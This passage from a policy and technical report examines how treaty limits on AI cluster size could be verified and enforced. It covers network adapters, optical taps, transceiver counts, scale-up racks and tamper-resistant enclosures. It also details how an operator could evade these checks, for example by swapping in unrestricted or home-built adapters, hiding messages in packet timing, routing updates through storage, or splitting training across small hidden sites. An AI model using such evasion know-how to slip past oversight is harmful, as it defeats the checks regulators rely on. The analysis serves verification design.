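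That pod would probably have no record of the conversation. Inference systems cache intermediate results for text the model has already read, so they don't have to process it again. *Why LLM Inference Needs a New Kind of Router* (Deshpande, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) explains that these caches take a lot of computation to rebuild, and that whether a pod has the right one often determines how quickly it can answer. A router that chose randomly among 100 pods would send a conversation's next request to the same pod only 1% of the time.

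An agent might build up 100,000 tokens of history and then use a tool 50 times. If each new pod has to reread the entire history, the pods process about 5 million tokens in total, which would take a whole rack about 22 seconds at the corrected speed. The cap leaves room for the repeated text, but the operator would need more accelerators to process it.

Operators have been moving toward more careful routing. llm-d's *Predicted Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs* reports that choosing pods by their predicted response time reduced delays by up to 40% in some of Google's production clusters. Random routing would lose those gains. Lucid suggests that an overloaded pod could signal the router to stop sending it new requests for a short time, perhaps 10 seconds. The router would have to limit how many pods could do this at once, or an evader could use the pauses to steer messages to chosen racks.

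Lucid expects ordinary text generation to need only modest changes. Interactive debugging, fine-tuning and research with custom code would be much harder to fit into the design. Developers would have to move some of that work to machines outside the pods, where the verifier would need another way to monitor it.

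## What can optical transceivers and cable taps do?

A transceiver can set the speed of its own link, but it has no information about the size of the cluster. No one appears to have published a proposal for enforcing a cluster-size limit in transceivers. Researchers have studied network taps in much more detail, mainly as a way to detect violations.

### Inside a transceiver

A pluggable transceiver is a small module that slides into a port on a switch or network adapter. Its laser sends light into the fiber, and its detector turns incoming light back into an electrical signal. Most fast modules also have a small controller and a signal processor that corrects distortion.

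The controller communicates with the switch or adapter (the host) over a slow two-wire connection separate from the data path. OIF, an industry group that writes optical networking standards, maintains the common rules for this connection. According to OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a module reports its vendor, part number, serial number and the types of traffic it supports, and the host selects one of those types. The module also signals an alarm if it overheats or stops receiving light.

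A module therefore has data on its link speed, signal state and identity. It normally cannot identify which accelerators are communicating, because it converts bits without reading packet addresses.

Future modules may differ in how much they can do. In June 2026, OIF (2026) announced a project on 1.6 Tbit/s modules that encrypt Ethernet traffic themselves, which would require them to process packets and hold keys. But in 2025 it released a standard for modules that save power by leaving signal processing to the host's chip. These modules have no signal processor in which engineers could put a limit.

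### Modules with a fixed low speed

The closest published idea to a speed-limited transceiver is the "approved low-interconnect cables" mentioned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would monitor the supply chain to make sure nobody had altered the cables to run faster. The paper doesn't specify which part of the cable would set the speed.

One advantage of a fixed-speed link over a rate limiter is that unused capacity can't accumulate for a later burst. A 1 Gbit/s link carries at most 125 MB in any second, however long it has been idle. One such link per rack would match Lucid Computing's proposed cap without a traffic shaper.

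The modules in AI networks are much faster. OIF (2025) gives speeds of 100 Gbit/s to 1.6 Tbit/s for modules that use its management rules. Even at 100 Gbit/s, sending the 2 GB compressed update of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 0.16 seconds.

A bigger weakness is that an operator can swap a slow module for a fast one within seconds. Operators like pluggable modules partly because they are easy to replace. To prevent a swap, the port would have to reject fast modules, so the switch or adapter would be enforcing the limit.

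### Modules that prove their identity

A port that accepts only approved modules needs a reliable way to recognize them. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so each module would have to prove its identity with a private key, as accelerators would under Fixed Set.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for the BlueField-3 DPU, the NVLink 6 switch chip and several of the company's network adapters. It is unclear whether any transceiver supports attestation. Hosts can update a transceiver's firmware with standard commands, so a verifier would need some control over those updates.

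Even a perfect identity check would show only that the port held an approved module. It would not show whether the link was within a pod or between two pods, because the same module works on both.

### Counting modules

The number of transceivers roughly indicates how many fast links exist, because an optical link normally needs one at each end. Cisco's 256-accelerator network has 512 fibers, with 1,024 ends. Its parts list includes 768 transceivers, which is also the number of ports on its 12 switches. The list probably leaves out the 256 transceivers at the servers' end, so an inspector who relied on it would undercount.

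Switches and adapters can inventory their transceivers automatically by reading each one's serial number. The operator controls the reporting software, so inspectors would have to check a sample of ports themselves. A log of lost-signal alarms could also show when someone had unplugged or moved a fiber.

A count of transceivers doesn't show how the links are arranged. An operator could use the same transceivers to build one large cluster or several small ones. A count also misses short copper links, which don't need transceivers. Tracking transceivers from the factory would be harder. Manufacturers shipped more than 20 million 400 and 800 Gbit/s transceivers in 2024, according to figures that nacicankaya cites. A cluster like Cisco's would use 1,024, or about 0.005% of that total. Counting is therefore most useful inside a known data center, as a check on the operator's description of its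 network.

### Optics inside the switch

Co-packaged optics put the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, which saves power and fits more bandwidth into the same space. OIF published the first standard for a co-packaged module in 2023. Each module carries eight 400 Gbit/s links, so a 51.2 Tbit/s switch would need 16 modules.

This design makes it hard for an operator to replace a slow module with a fast one. It also prevents inspectors from swapping in slower modules or counting modules separately from switches, so a speed limit would have to be part of the switch.

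Some co-packaged designs keep the laser in a separate pluggable unit, for which OIF has a standard. In principle, inspectors could remove those lasers to disable a switch's optical ports, although an operator with spare lasers could restore the ports.

OIF is also working on a 12.8 Tbit/s module that would sit close to the switch chip or the accelerator. If fibers ran directly from accelerators, traffic could bypass the network adapters and any cluster-size cap built into them, but a tap on those fibers could still record it.

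### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch steers light from one fiber to another without converting it to an electrical signal or reading packets. Its settings determine which machines have a direct link. A verifier who controlled those settings could enforce a partner list physically, because no light would pass between machines not listed as partners.

Google uses these switches in its TPU pods, which can contain more than 9,000 accelerators. Within a pod, copper cables link TPUs into smaller groups called cubes. Turning off the optical paths between cubes would divide the pod without changing any accelerators.

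An optical circuit switch can't impose a bandwidth cap, because each path is either open at full speed or closed. Groups separated by the switch would still need a slow connection for users' requests. Machines with direct links to two groups could also relay data between them. A camera can show that a cable is unplugged, but it can't easily show which way a switch is steering the light.

### Splitting the light in a fiber

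A passive tap uses an optical splitter to send a small share of a fiber's light to monitoring equipment, while the rest continues to the receiver. It needs no power and adds almost no delay, but it weakens the main signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

loss = −10 × log₁₀(share of light that continues)

Diverting 10% of the light weakens the signal on the main link by 0.46 dB, and diverting 5% weakens it by 0.22 dB. Imperfections in the splitter and its joints can add another 0.3 dB of loss.

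Each link can tolerate only a limited total loss, which for one common type of 400 Gbit/s link is 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light. Four connectors typically use up 1.4 dB and a 10% tap about 0.76 dB, leaving roughly 0.5 dB. nacicankaya considers both 5% and 10% taps feasible on single-mode links between large groups of servers, but rates 0.5 to 1.5 dB of headroom as marginal. Meta's measurements show that some links in its data centers already receive much less light than others, so even a small extra loss could cause more failures across a large network.

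A 5% tap is safer for the main link than a 10% tap but gives the monitor a weaker signal. At 400 Gbit/s, a good ordinary detector can usually read a 10% sample, while a 5% sample needs a more sensitive one. Upcoming 1.6 Tbit/s modules use a faster signal, and a tapped sample of it would probably need amplification.

Passive taps work best on single-mode fiber. Its core is about 9 micrometers wide, so light can take only one path, and suitable amplifiers exist at its wavelengths to strengthen the light sent to the monitor. Multimode fiber works with cheaper lasers, but its core is about 50 micrometers wide, so light takes many paths and the signal spreads out. Its loss limits are so tight that only a 5% tap is feasible, and only with direct cabling. No suitable amplifier exists at its usual wavelength. One 400 Gbit/s multimode format also uses 16 fibers per link, each of which would need a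 splitter.

Operators can replace multimode links with single-mode ones. nacicankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1% to the cost of a data center if done from the start, or about 1% as a full retrofit. The industry is already moving toward single-mode fiber. Google's pods are a harder case, because light travels in both directions through the same fiber at the same wavelength. A tap would have to separate the two directions, which would lose more light, and the optical circuit switches already cause much of the loss the link can tolerate.

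### Why copper is harder

A tap can't passively split a fast copper link, so it has to receive the electrical signal and reconstruct the data. On the newest links, the receiver may have to compensate for a loss of 45 dB, which leaves about 1/30,000 of the original power.

A switch maker could add circuits that copy traffic inside the chip, where the data is already digital. This wouldn't delay the main traffic, but only the chip's manufacturer could do it. Another option is to insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends the signal. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied data. nacicankaya expects either approach to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. The problem will grow as more accelerators fit into copper-linked racks.

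### Active taps

An active tap receives all the traffic on a link and retransmits it. This lets it remove hidden messages that a passive tap would only record, such as information an operator might encode in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that combines both kinds of tap at the data center's outside boundary. The active part evens out the timing of packets and overwrites the free header fields with random values. The operator and verifier generate those values together, each committing to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can hide a message in them. A passive splitter on the verifier's line lets the operator see everything the gateway reports. Neither side therefore has to trust the other's processors. The gateway has not been built,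 but the team expects a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Active taps add delay, and a failed one can cut off the link. nacicankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day from inference, so an outage would be expensive. nacicankaya recommends active taps at the outer boundary, where traffic is light, and passive taps on the faster internal networks.

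### The cost at the outside boundary

In April 2026, nacicankaya estimated that taps at a data center's outside boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center itself. The estimate starts with 256 GPUs, which can generate about 385,000 tokens of text per second. Online services often send each token in its own formatted message of roughly 250 bytes, which brings the total to 96 MB/s, or 0.77 Gbit/s. A data center with 200,000 GPUs has about 781 groups of 256 and would send around 600 Gbit/s.

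The cost example allows for 100 times as much traffic, or 60 Tbit/s. At 400 Gbit/s per link, that requires 150 links. Each needs two transceivers and one FPGA, a chip that engineers can program to process data in dedicated circuits:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

The taps would cost about 0.0095% as much as xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with 200,000 GPUs that Epoch AI estimates cost about $9.3 billion. At the traffic level originally estimated, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, and they would cost about $12,000.

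These figures cover only parts. They leave out development, installation and the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the taps. The amount of traffic is also uncertain, because nacicankaya had no data on how much crosses the boundary of a large AI data center. But even if the traffic estimate were ten times too low, the parts would make up only about 0.1% of the total cost.

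Ordinary formatted output from 256 GPUs takes an estimated 96 MB/s, about 770 times the strictest proposed bandwidth cap of 125 KB/s. An operator under a strict cap would have to add the formatting outside the pod.

The required electronics are partly proven. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record trading traffic. Amodo Design showed that a server with a 32-core processor could compute digital fingerprints of 400 Gbit/s of traffic if the packets were at least 1,500 bytes. That approach would need a separate server for every link. FPGAs should take up much less space, but Amodo had not yet tested them.

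### The cost inside the data center

Tapping the optical part of the network between accelerators would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center, according to nacicankaya. The low figure is for links between units of 256 GPUs. Each of a unit's 256 outside links would have a passive splitter, and an optical circuit switch would send the light from one randomly chosen link to an FPGA. The parts would cost about $25,000 for a unit worth $12 million. Tapping links deeper in the network would cost more, partly because the operator may have to replace multimode transceivers.

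Random sampling would quickly find conventional training, which keeps many links busy, but could take much longer to find training with rare, compressed updates. A 2 GB update takes only 0.04 seconds on a single 400 Gbit/s link. If an operator sent one every 20 minutes, a device watching one random link out of 256 would be on the right link during an update about once every 3.6 days. Receivers on all 256 links could count every byte in one direction, but at $450 each they would cost about $115,000, or 1% of the unit's price, not including any counting electronics.

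Supply is another obstacle. A world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 390,000 optical circuit switches, at one for every 256 H100-equivalents. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029, though more recent forecasts are higher. nacicankaya therefore suggests starting with the outside boundary, then adding taps to storage networks over several months to a year, and to the networks between accelerators over several years.

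### Recording traffic and slowing it down

A passive tap detects violations but doesn't prevent them, because it can't hold back the light that continues to the receiver. A traffic shaper, which stores packets and releases them slowly, can prevent violations.

An active tap also handles every packet before sending it on, so engineers could turn it into a shaper by adding a rate limit. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that sits at the outside boundary, where it can't limit cluster size because traffic between pods never reaches it. The gateway is meant to keep an operator from secretly getting the results of secret workloads out, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the workloads themselves.

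Enforcing a cluster-size limit would require a device at the edge of each pod. At nacicankaya's prices, one FPGA and two transceivers cost $5,900. Equipping 781 pods of 256 GPUs each would cost about $4.6 million, or 0.05% of the cost of Colossus 1. The operator would also have to remove all other fast links between the pods.

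## Which connections would each placement miss?

MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, far below the capacity of one modern rack. NVIDIA lists the 16-bit speed of its GB200 NVL72 rack as 360,000 trillion operations per second. A single H100 reaches 1,979 trillion, according to NVIDIA. Both figures assume sparsity, which ordinary training can't use, so the realistic peak is half of each:

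180,000 / 989.5 ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

The rack therefore has about 11 times the permitted computing power. Its 13.4 TB of accelerator memory is also more than 10 times the draft's memory limit.

Network adapters and scale-out switches would miss connections between accelerators inside an NVLink rack. SemiAnalysis notes that a large model can spread across dozens of the rack's accelerators without using InfiniBand or Ethernet. Only the accelerators and the NVLink switches handle this traffic, so only they could enforce a limit low enough to apply within a single rack.

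A treaty could instead require smaller units. NVIDIA also offers the GB200 NVL4, which links four accelerators of the same generation. At the same speed and memory per chip, it would have about 10 H100-equivalents and 744 GB of memory, within both of MIRI's limits. Traffic between such units would have to pass through an adapter, where a cap could apply. But this wouldn't help with larger racks that operators already own.

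A higher limit would also make adapters more useful. Three NVL72 racks have 216 accelerators, which is below the 256 in the BIS example from 2023. Adapters and scale-out switches could enforce a limit of that size on NVIDIA's racks, but not on the much larger units from Google and Huawei.

### Scale-up units with thousands of accelerators

Google's TPU 8t "superpod" has 9,600 accelerators (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Each has 216 GB of memory, so the superpod has about 2.07 million GB, or 1,620 times MIRI's limit. It can perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second at 4-bit precision. The revoked Executive Order 14110 named no number format, so that speed could have put the superpod over the order's reporting threshold.

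All of this happens before traffic reaches Virgo, Google's scale-out network for these chips. Virgo can connect over 134,000 of them, or about 14 superpods. A limit enforced in Virgo's switches could stop superpods from connecting to each other, but it couldn't keep a cluster below 9,600 chips. Older TPUs have the same problem. Based on Rahman's figures, a TPU v5p pod with 8,960 chips is equivalent to about 4,150 H100s, or 260 times MIRI's limit.

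Huawei calls its scale-up units SuperPoDs and describes each as a single logical machine. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950, with 8,192 accelerators, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488. The Atlas 960 appears to be the largest scale-up unit any company has announced. TrendForce reported that Huawei planned to release it in late 2027, the same year NVIDIA planned to release its NVL576.

Huawei's products have since reached customers, though not always at full size. The Atlas 950 it exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators. By September, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its older 384-accelerator units, and the newer generation was in commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports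 that Huawei also planned to offer cloud access to Ascend 950 clusters outside China from November 30.

At the September event, Huawei presented a unit with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. It is unclear whether this replaces the planned version with 15,488.

AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes a smaller unit, the Helios rack, which has as many accelerators as NVIDIA's (72) but more than twice the memory. The table compares units by memory because the companies don't all publish speeds in the same number format.

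| Scale-up unit | Accelerators | Status | Memory relative to MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | In use | 10 times |
| AMD Helios | 72 | Introduced July 2026 | 24 times |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | Over 1,000 deployed | 38 times |
| Google TPU 8i pod | Up to 1,152 | Announced April 2026 | 260 times |
| Huawei Ascend 960 unit | 4,096 | Chips due in 2027 | 780 times |
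| Huawei Atlas 950 | Up to 8,192 | In commercial use | Over 780 times |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | Announced April 2026 | 1,620 times |

### Dividing the largest units at their optical links

A verifier who controlled the optical links in Google's or Huawei's units could split the units into copper-linked groups, but those groups would still be too big.

Each Atlas 950 compute cabinet has 64 accelerators. The system uses electrical links inside each cabinet and optical switches between cabinets, according to 陶 (2026), *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, on the Chinese technology site IT168. The full system has 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets (Techzine, *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*). The communication cabinets would be convenient for inspectors to monitor, but monitoring only those could miss traffic that stays inside a compute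 cabinet. If Huawei's 8-bit speeds exclude sparsity, each compute cabinet alone matches about 32 H100s, twice MIRI's limit.

In Google's TPU 8i pods, copper links connect chips in groups of 32, and optical circuit switches connect the groups. Each group has 9,216 GB of memory, about seven times the limit. A single four-chip board has 1,152 GB, just below the limit. A verifier would need control over the copper links or the chips to divide the pod into pieces that small.

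Pluggable transceivers are also disappearing from some of these networks. In Huawei's 4,096-accelerator unit, 5,500 optical units replace 40,000 pluggable 800 Gbit/s modules that inspectors could otherwise have counted.

### Cables that bypass the switches

Limits in packet switches or network adapters would miss traffic between accelerators that connect directly to one another, as Google's TPUs do. TPU 8t chips, for example, are linked in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. A limit in the accelerator could cover this traffic, and optical circuit switches could interrupt some of the routes.

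NVIDIA's H100 NVL, a version of the H100 for ordinary servers, can connect to a neighboring card through an NVLink bridge at 600 GB/s. A treaty that restricted only NVLink switches would miss this connection, though the bridge suits small groups of cards rather than large clusters.

An operator can also cable one server's adapters directly to another's. With eight accelerator ports per server, as in Cisco's cluster, each server in a group of nine could connect directly to the other eight. That would join 72 H100s, 4.5 times MIRI's limit, without a switch.

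Servers cabled directly to each other in a ring need only two ports each, however many servers take part. A common way to average gradients is for each server to add its own to the partial sums it receives and pass them on around the ring. The ring contains no switches, so a limit on their number would have no effect. A limit in the adapters would cover it, because every cable connects two adapters.

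### Storage and management networks

A cap on the main scale-out network is of little use if accelerators can send the same data through storage. Google's TPU 8t racks connect to Virgo for communication between accelerators and to a separate network, Jupiter, for storage and other services. A feature called TPUDirect Storage lets the chips exchange data with storage systems without involving the server's main processor. One group of accelerators could save its update as a file for another group to read.

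A partner list might miss two groups exchanging a file through a storage server, because each group communicates only with the server, which it needs for legitimate work. A bandwidth cap that includes storage traffic would still slow the transfer. Encryption in the accelerators could also stop the second group from reading the file, as long as the storage system didn't give it a readable copy.

AMD's Helios rack also has two types of adapter for external connections. Its Salina DPUs connect it to users and storage, while its Vulcano adapters provide up to 2.4 Tbit/s of scale-out bandwidth per accelerator. The Vulcano adapters alone could move DeepSeek-R1's 1.34 TB of gradients out of a rack in about 0.06 seconds. A limit would have to apply to both types, since a strict cap on one would lead an evader to use the other.

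nacicankaya notes that some operators keep their computing, storage and management networks physically separate, while others run several of them through shared switches. Separate networks are easier to verify because an inspector can see where a cable goes, whereas an operator can forge the address on a packet. But each network then needs its own limit, including the slow management networks, which can still carry compressed updates.

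Sarbakysh and Moskvin would therefore require the operator to attest that the monitoring software accounts for every link between servers. The attestation depends on a complete list of links, which the software can't compile by itself.

### Undeclared adapters and wireless links

A limit in the declared adapters can't affect an undeclared adapter, but a switch might detect that adapter if the operator plugged it into a monitored port. If the operator instead connected it to an undeclared switch or directly to another server, only a limit in the accelerator would still apply.

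Wireless links also avoid switches and fiber taps. They are too slow for conventional training but could carry compressed updates. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model with 2 GB updates, each of which would take 160 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. Their groups of accelerators trained for 20 minutes between updates, so sending one at that speed would add about 13% to each round. Receiving the other groups' updates could take much longer.

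### Links between data centers

Large training runs can now span more than one building. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can combine more than a million TPUs into a single training cluster, over seven times as many as one Virgo network can connect. Rahman describes an Epoch AI study of a possible system with 23 large data centers, 4,800 km of fiber and 10 GW of power.

A cap at the edge of each pod covers these links, because an update has to leave the pod before it can leave the building. The traffic also passes through any device at the data center's outer boundary, but that device may not be able to identify it as training traffic. Google's training run across four regions used links of at most 5 Gbit/s. That is less than 1% of the user traffic nacicankaya estimates for a data center with 200,000 GPUs, so a limit on the total volume would probably miss it.

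### Coverage of each path

The table assumes that each device works as intended and that accelerators have limits on every route out of the chip. Older accelerators have no such limits, so an operator could build a cluster from them regardless of the limits in newer chips.

| Path | Accelerator | Network adapter | Switch | Tap or shaper on fiber | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an NVLink rack | Yes | No | Scale-up switches only | No | The traffic stays on copper inside the rack |
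| Direct cables between accelerators | Yes | No | No | Optical links only | The chips forward the data themselves, partly over copper |
| Scale-out network between pods | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wiring | Yes, on every outgoing fiber | Traffic within one leaf switch never crosses a spine |
| Direct cables between servers | Yes | Yes | No | Known fibers only | The cable runs from adapter to adapter |
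| Storage and management networks | Yes | If the limit covers those ports | If the limit covers those switches | If the device covers those fibers | The traffic may use separate equipment |
| Undeclared adapters and wireless links | Yes | No | Only through a monitored port | No | Declared devices measure only their own traffic |
| Links between data centers | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the pod's edge | Yes, at the pod's edge | At the outer boundary, updates can blend into user traffic |
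| Undeclared sites | Only with a very low cap | No | No | No | Ordinary internet equipment is enough |

### Training on many small undeclared sites

An operator might avoid declared data centers entirely. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits its computing power to stay below a regulatory threshold. The paper distinguishes training across several clusters from decentralized projects that combine contributions from a community. The operator in MIRI's analysis takes the first approach, as a single developer using many small clusters.

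In that analysis, Rahman simulated a well-funded developer with up to 16 H100-equivalents at each site. The simulations use DiLoCo-type training, and in most of them each site has a 100 Mbit/s internet connection with a 100-millisecond delay.

The developer has about two years. A longer run would make little sense, because a competitor could start later with better hardware and methods and still finish first. Rahman estimates the maximum useful time as:

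T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow them to 6%, 50% and 3% a year. Converting these to continuous rates gives a limit of 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030), or about 2.03 years. At today's growth rates, the limit would be about four and a half months.

Spreading the work out also makes it less effective. Sites lose some efficiency when they compress updates, exchange them rarely and average results from many copies of the model. In addition, each site can hold only a fairly small model, which the developer then trains on far more data than would be ideal. Rahman expresses these losses as two factors, η and χ:

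quality-adjusted compute = raw compute × η × χ

For a run of 10^25 operations, the cheapest arrangement has 34 sites, each with 16 NVIDIA GH200 accelerators. Together they perform about 2.77 × 10^25 raw operations. With η at 0.37, that is equivalent to 10^25 operations in a normal cluster, but with χ at 0.625, the finished model is only as good as one a normal cluster could train with 6.4 × 10^24 operations.

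| Training compute, after losses from distribution | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The results suggest that an evader could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations quite cheaply. They give less support to Rahman's conclusion that such training could match current frontier models, because even the largest run is equivalent to only about a third of the 6.6 × 10^25 operations Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

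The figures for large runs are also uncertain. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with up to 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The simulations assume that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the operation secret for two years, though Rahman finds that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins.

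### The memory threshold

A limit on computing power alone favors older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s fall just below 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 GB of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s. Each site can then train a larger model, which reduces the losses.

Rahman therefore proposed the 1,280 GB threshold that MIRI added to its draft. The threshold would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates the added cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about 50%, less than the near doubling that MIRI's earlier summary gave for frontier-scale models.

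MIRI also argued in its summary that a secret network would be hard to protect from whistleblowers, because it would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. The simulated runs need far fewer. If the memory threshold made the 34-site run use five times as many sites, it would have about 170, which a small, loyal team might be able to maintain. The whistleblower argument is much stronger for a run with thousands of sites.

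### Detecting the sites

Internet monitoring is unlikely to reveal the network. Each site could train with less than 40 Mbit/s of traffic, while the average US connection uploads at 57 Mbit/s and downloads at 310 Mbit/s. The developer could also encrypt the traffic, vary its timing and route it through other servers. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very ineffective.

Slower connections would make evasion more expensive. At 30 Mbit/s, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $119 million, nearly four times as much as at 100 Mbit/s. But Rahman considers it impractical to slow everyone's internet to stop a few hidden sites. That objection doesn't apply inside declared data centers, where Sarbakysh and Moskvin study much stricter bandwidth caps on known machines.

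Rahman instead recommends chip registries, whistleblower programs and short-notice inspections. Inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, because training that uses newer methods can continue after losing some sites. A registry could also check where chips are by measuring how quickly they respond to nearby servers. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the response time puts an upper limit on the distance between chip and server.

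Rahman also suggests that Fixed Set would block the communication that distributed training needs, but this depends on how tightly it caps outside links. The BIS example uses a cap of 1 GB/s, which is 200 times the 40 Mbit/s (5 MB/s) that a site might use. In simulations, a 10^25 run costs billions of dollars only when bandwidth is down to about 1.25 MB/s per site, so a limit in the accelerators would need a cap near that level to seriously hinder a network of hidden sites.

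## How hard is each part to tamper with or replace?

An operator can get around a restricted device by altering it or replacing it with an ordinary one. Signed firmware and sealed cases make a device harder to alter, but they don't stop an operator from replacing it. Replacement is the bigger problem for network parts, because adapters, switches and transceivers are much cheaper and easier to find than accelerators.

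### Swapping in an ordinary part

Replacing all the accelerators in a 256-accelerator cluster like Cisco's would cost about $8 million at the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. The operator would also have to find accelerators without the limit. If every designer had adopted the limit, only older chips would lack it.

Removing a limit in the network costs far less. One unrestricted adapter per pod can carry thousands of times the traffic a strict cap allows, and operators already own plenty of ordinary adapters.

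A capable team can get around a ban on selling unrestricted adapters by building its own. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source design from ETH Zurich for remote direct memory access (RDMA), which runs on an FPGA at 100 Gbit/s and works with commercial adapters and switches. *SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete 200 Gbit/s adapter that Linux treats as an ordinary network card. Either would be fast enough to defeat a strict cap.

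An operator could replace an Ethernet switch about as easily as an adapter, and a transceiver even more easily. An NVLink switch is harder to replace because it uses NVIDIA's own type of link and fits into a rack designed around it.

### Pairing accelerators with approved parts

Replacing the adapter would fail if the accelerator worked only with approved adapters and encrypted the data it sent to them. The accelerator could check an adapter's identity as under Fixed Set, but that check alone would confirm only that an approved adapter was present. Without encryption, other devices in the server might still receive the data.

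Some of the technology for pairing accelerators with network adapters exists. NVIDIA's accelerators have a confidential computing mode that protects a customer's data from the server's owner. According to Petrie and Aarne, as of April 2025 this mode blocked other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. To use it for pairing, NVIDIA would have to let approved adapters access that memory and prevent the operator from turning the mode off.

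Pairing would also have to cover the server's main processor, which could otherwise pass the accelerator's data to an ordinary adapter.

Repairs would become more complicated, since a replacement adapter would need a signed approval before the accelerator accepted it. The parties could approve a stock of spares in advance, but inspectors would then have to track them.

Without help from the accelerator's designer, engineers can only enforce a limit with parts added outside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may be able to separate these retrofitted parts from the accelerator more easily. Someone could also divert accelerators before the parts are installed. An enclosure around both would make them harder to separate. Without one, the verifier has to rely on inspectors to notice a missing part.

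### Signed firmware and attestation

The easiest way to alter a device is often to change its firmware. Secure boot prevents this by checking the firmware's signature whenever the device starts.

The protection depends on who controls the signing key. A cloud company that designs its own adapters could sign firmware without the limit, so the device would have to require signatures from several parties, as Petrie and Aarne propose for FlexHEG updates.

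The verifier can check firmware remotely through attestation, which the H100 already supports with keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory.

Secure boot and attestation are less reliable if someone physically tampers with the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, a physical attack during startup can make some devices accept unsigned firmware, although designers can make this harder by repeating important checks. Ansari, citing a RAND report, writes that NVIDIA designed the H100's security features for clouds with many customers and that they don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

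*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for more secure accelerators that would run only signed code and protect a model even during a physical attack. Developers may want these features to keep their models secure, and a cluster-size limit could use them too.

### Seals, cameras and random checks

Seals and cameras can provide evidence of tampering, but they don't stop it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting both from nuclear monitoring. Data centers usually have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that the methods could be ready to use within one to three years.

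Some Cold War seals were reportedly breakable. Petrie and Aarne argue that an operator would still struggle to defeat seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing. Inspectors could check a random sample. If an operator has altered a share *p* of the devices and inspectors examine *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

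Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for random checks of traffic records, but it also applies to hardware. If the operator has altered 3% of the accelerators, examining 100 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. If the share is 0.1%, inspectors have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered device they examine, which is optimistic for changes inside a chip.

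Ansari expects companies to attack mainly through software, while states have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits. Editing thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a state, so Ansari considers a weakness planted during design or manufacturing the more serious threat. But expense is a weaker safeguard for a cluster-size limit, because an operator could defeat it by altering only a few accelerators.

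*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using seals and signing keys only alongside other defenses. This seems sensible because a seal can't reveal a weakness that was already in the chip when it left the factory.

### Enclosures that respond to intrusion

A tamper-responsive enclosure acts as soon as it detects a break-in. One common design has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures or radiation. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

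When the enclosure detects an intrusion, it erases the device's secret keys, so the device can no longer sign attestations or join an encrypted cluster. Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional response that permanently disables the accelerator by blowing fuses in the chip.

Another design derives the secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key. This works without a battery, but reading the key may take seconds. Active sensors can respond within milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using both.

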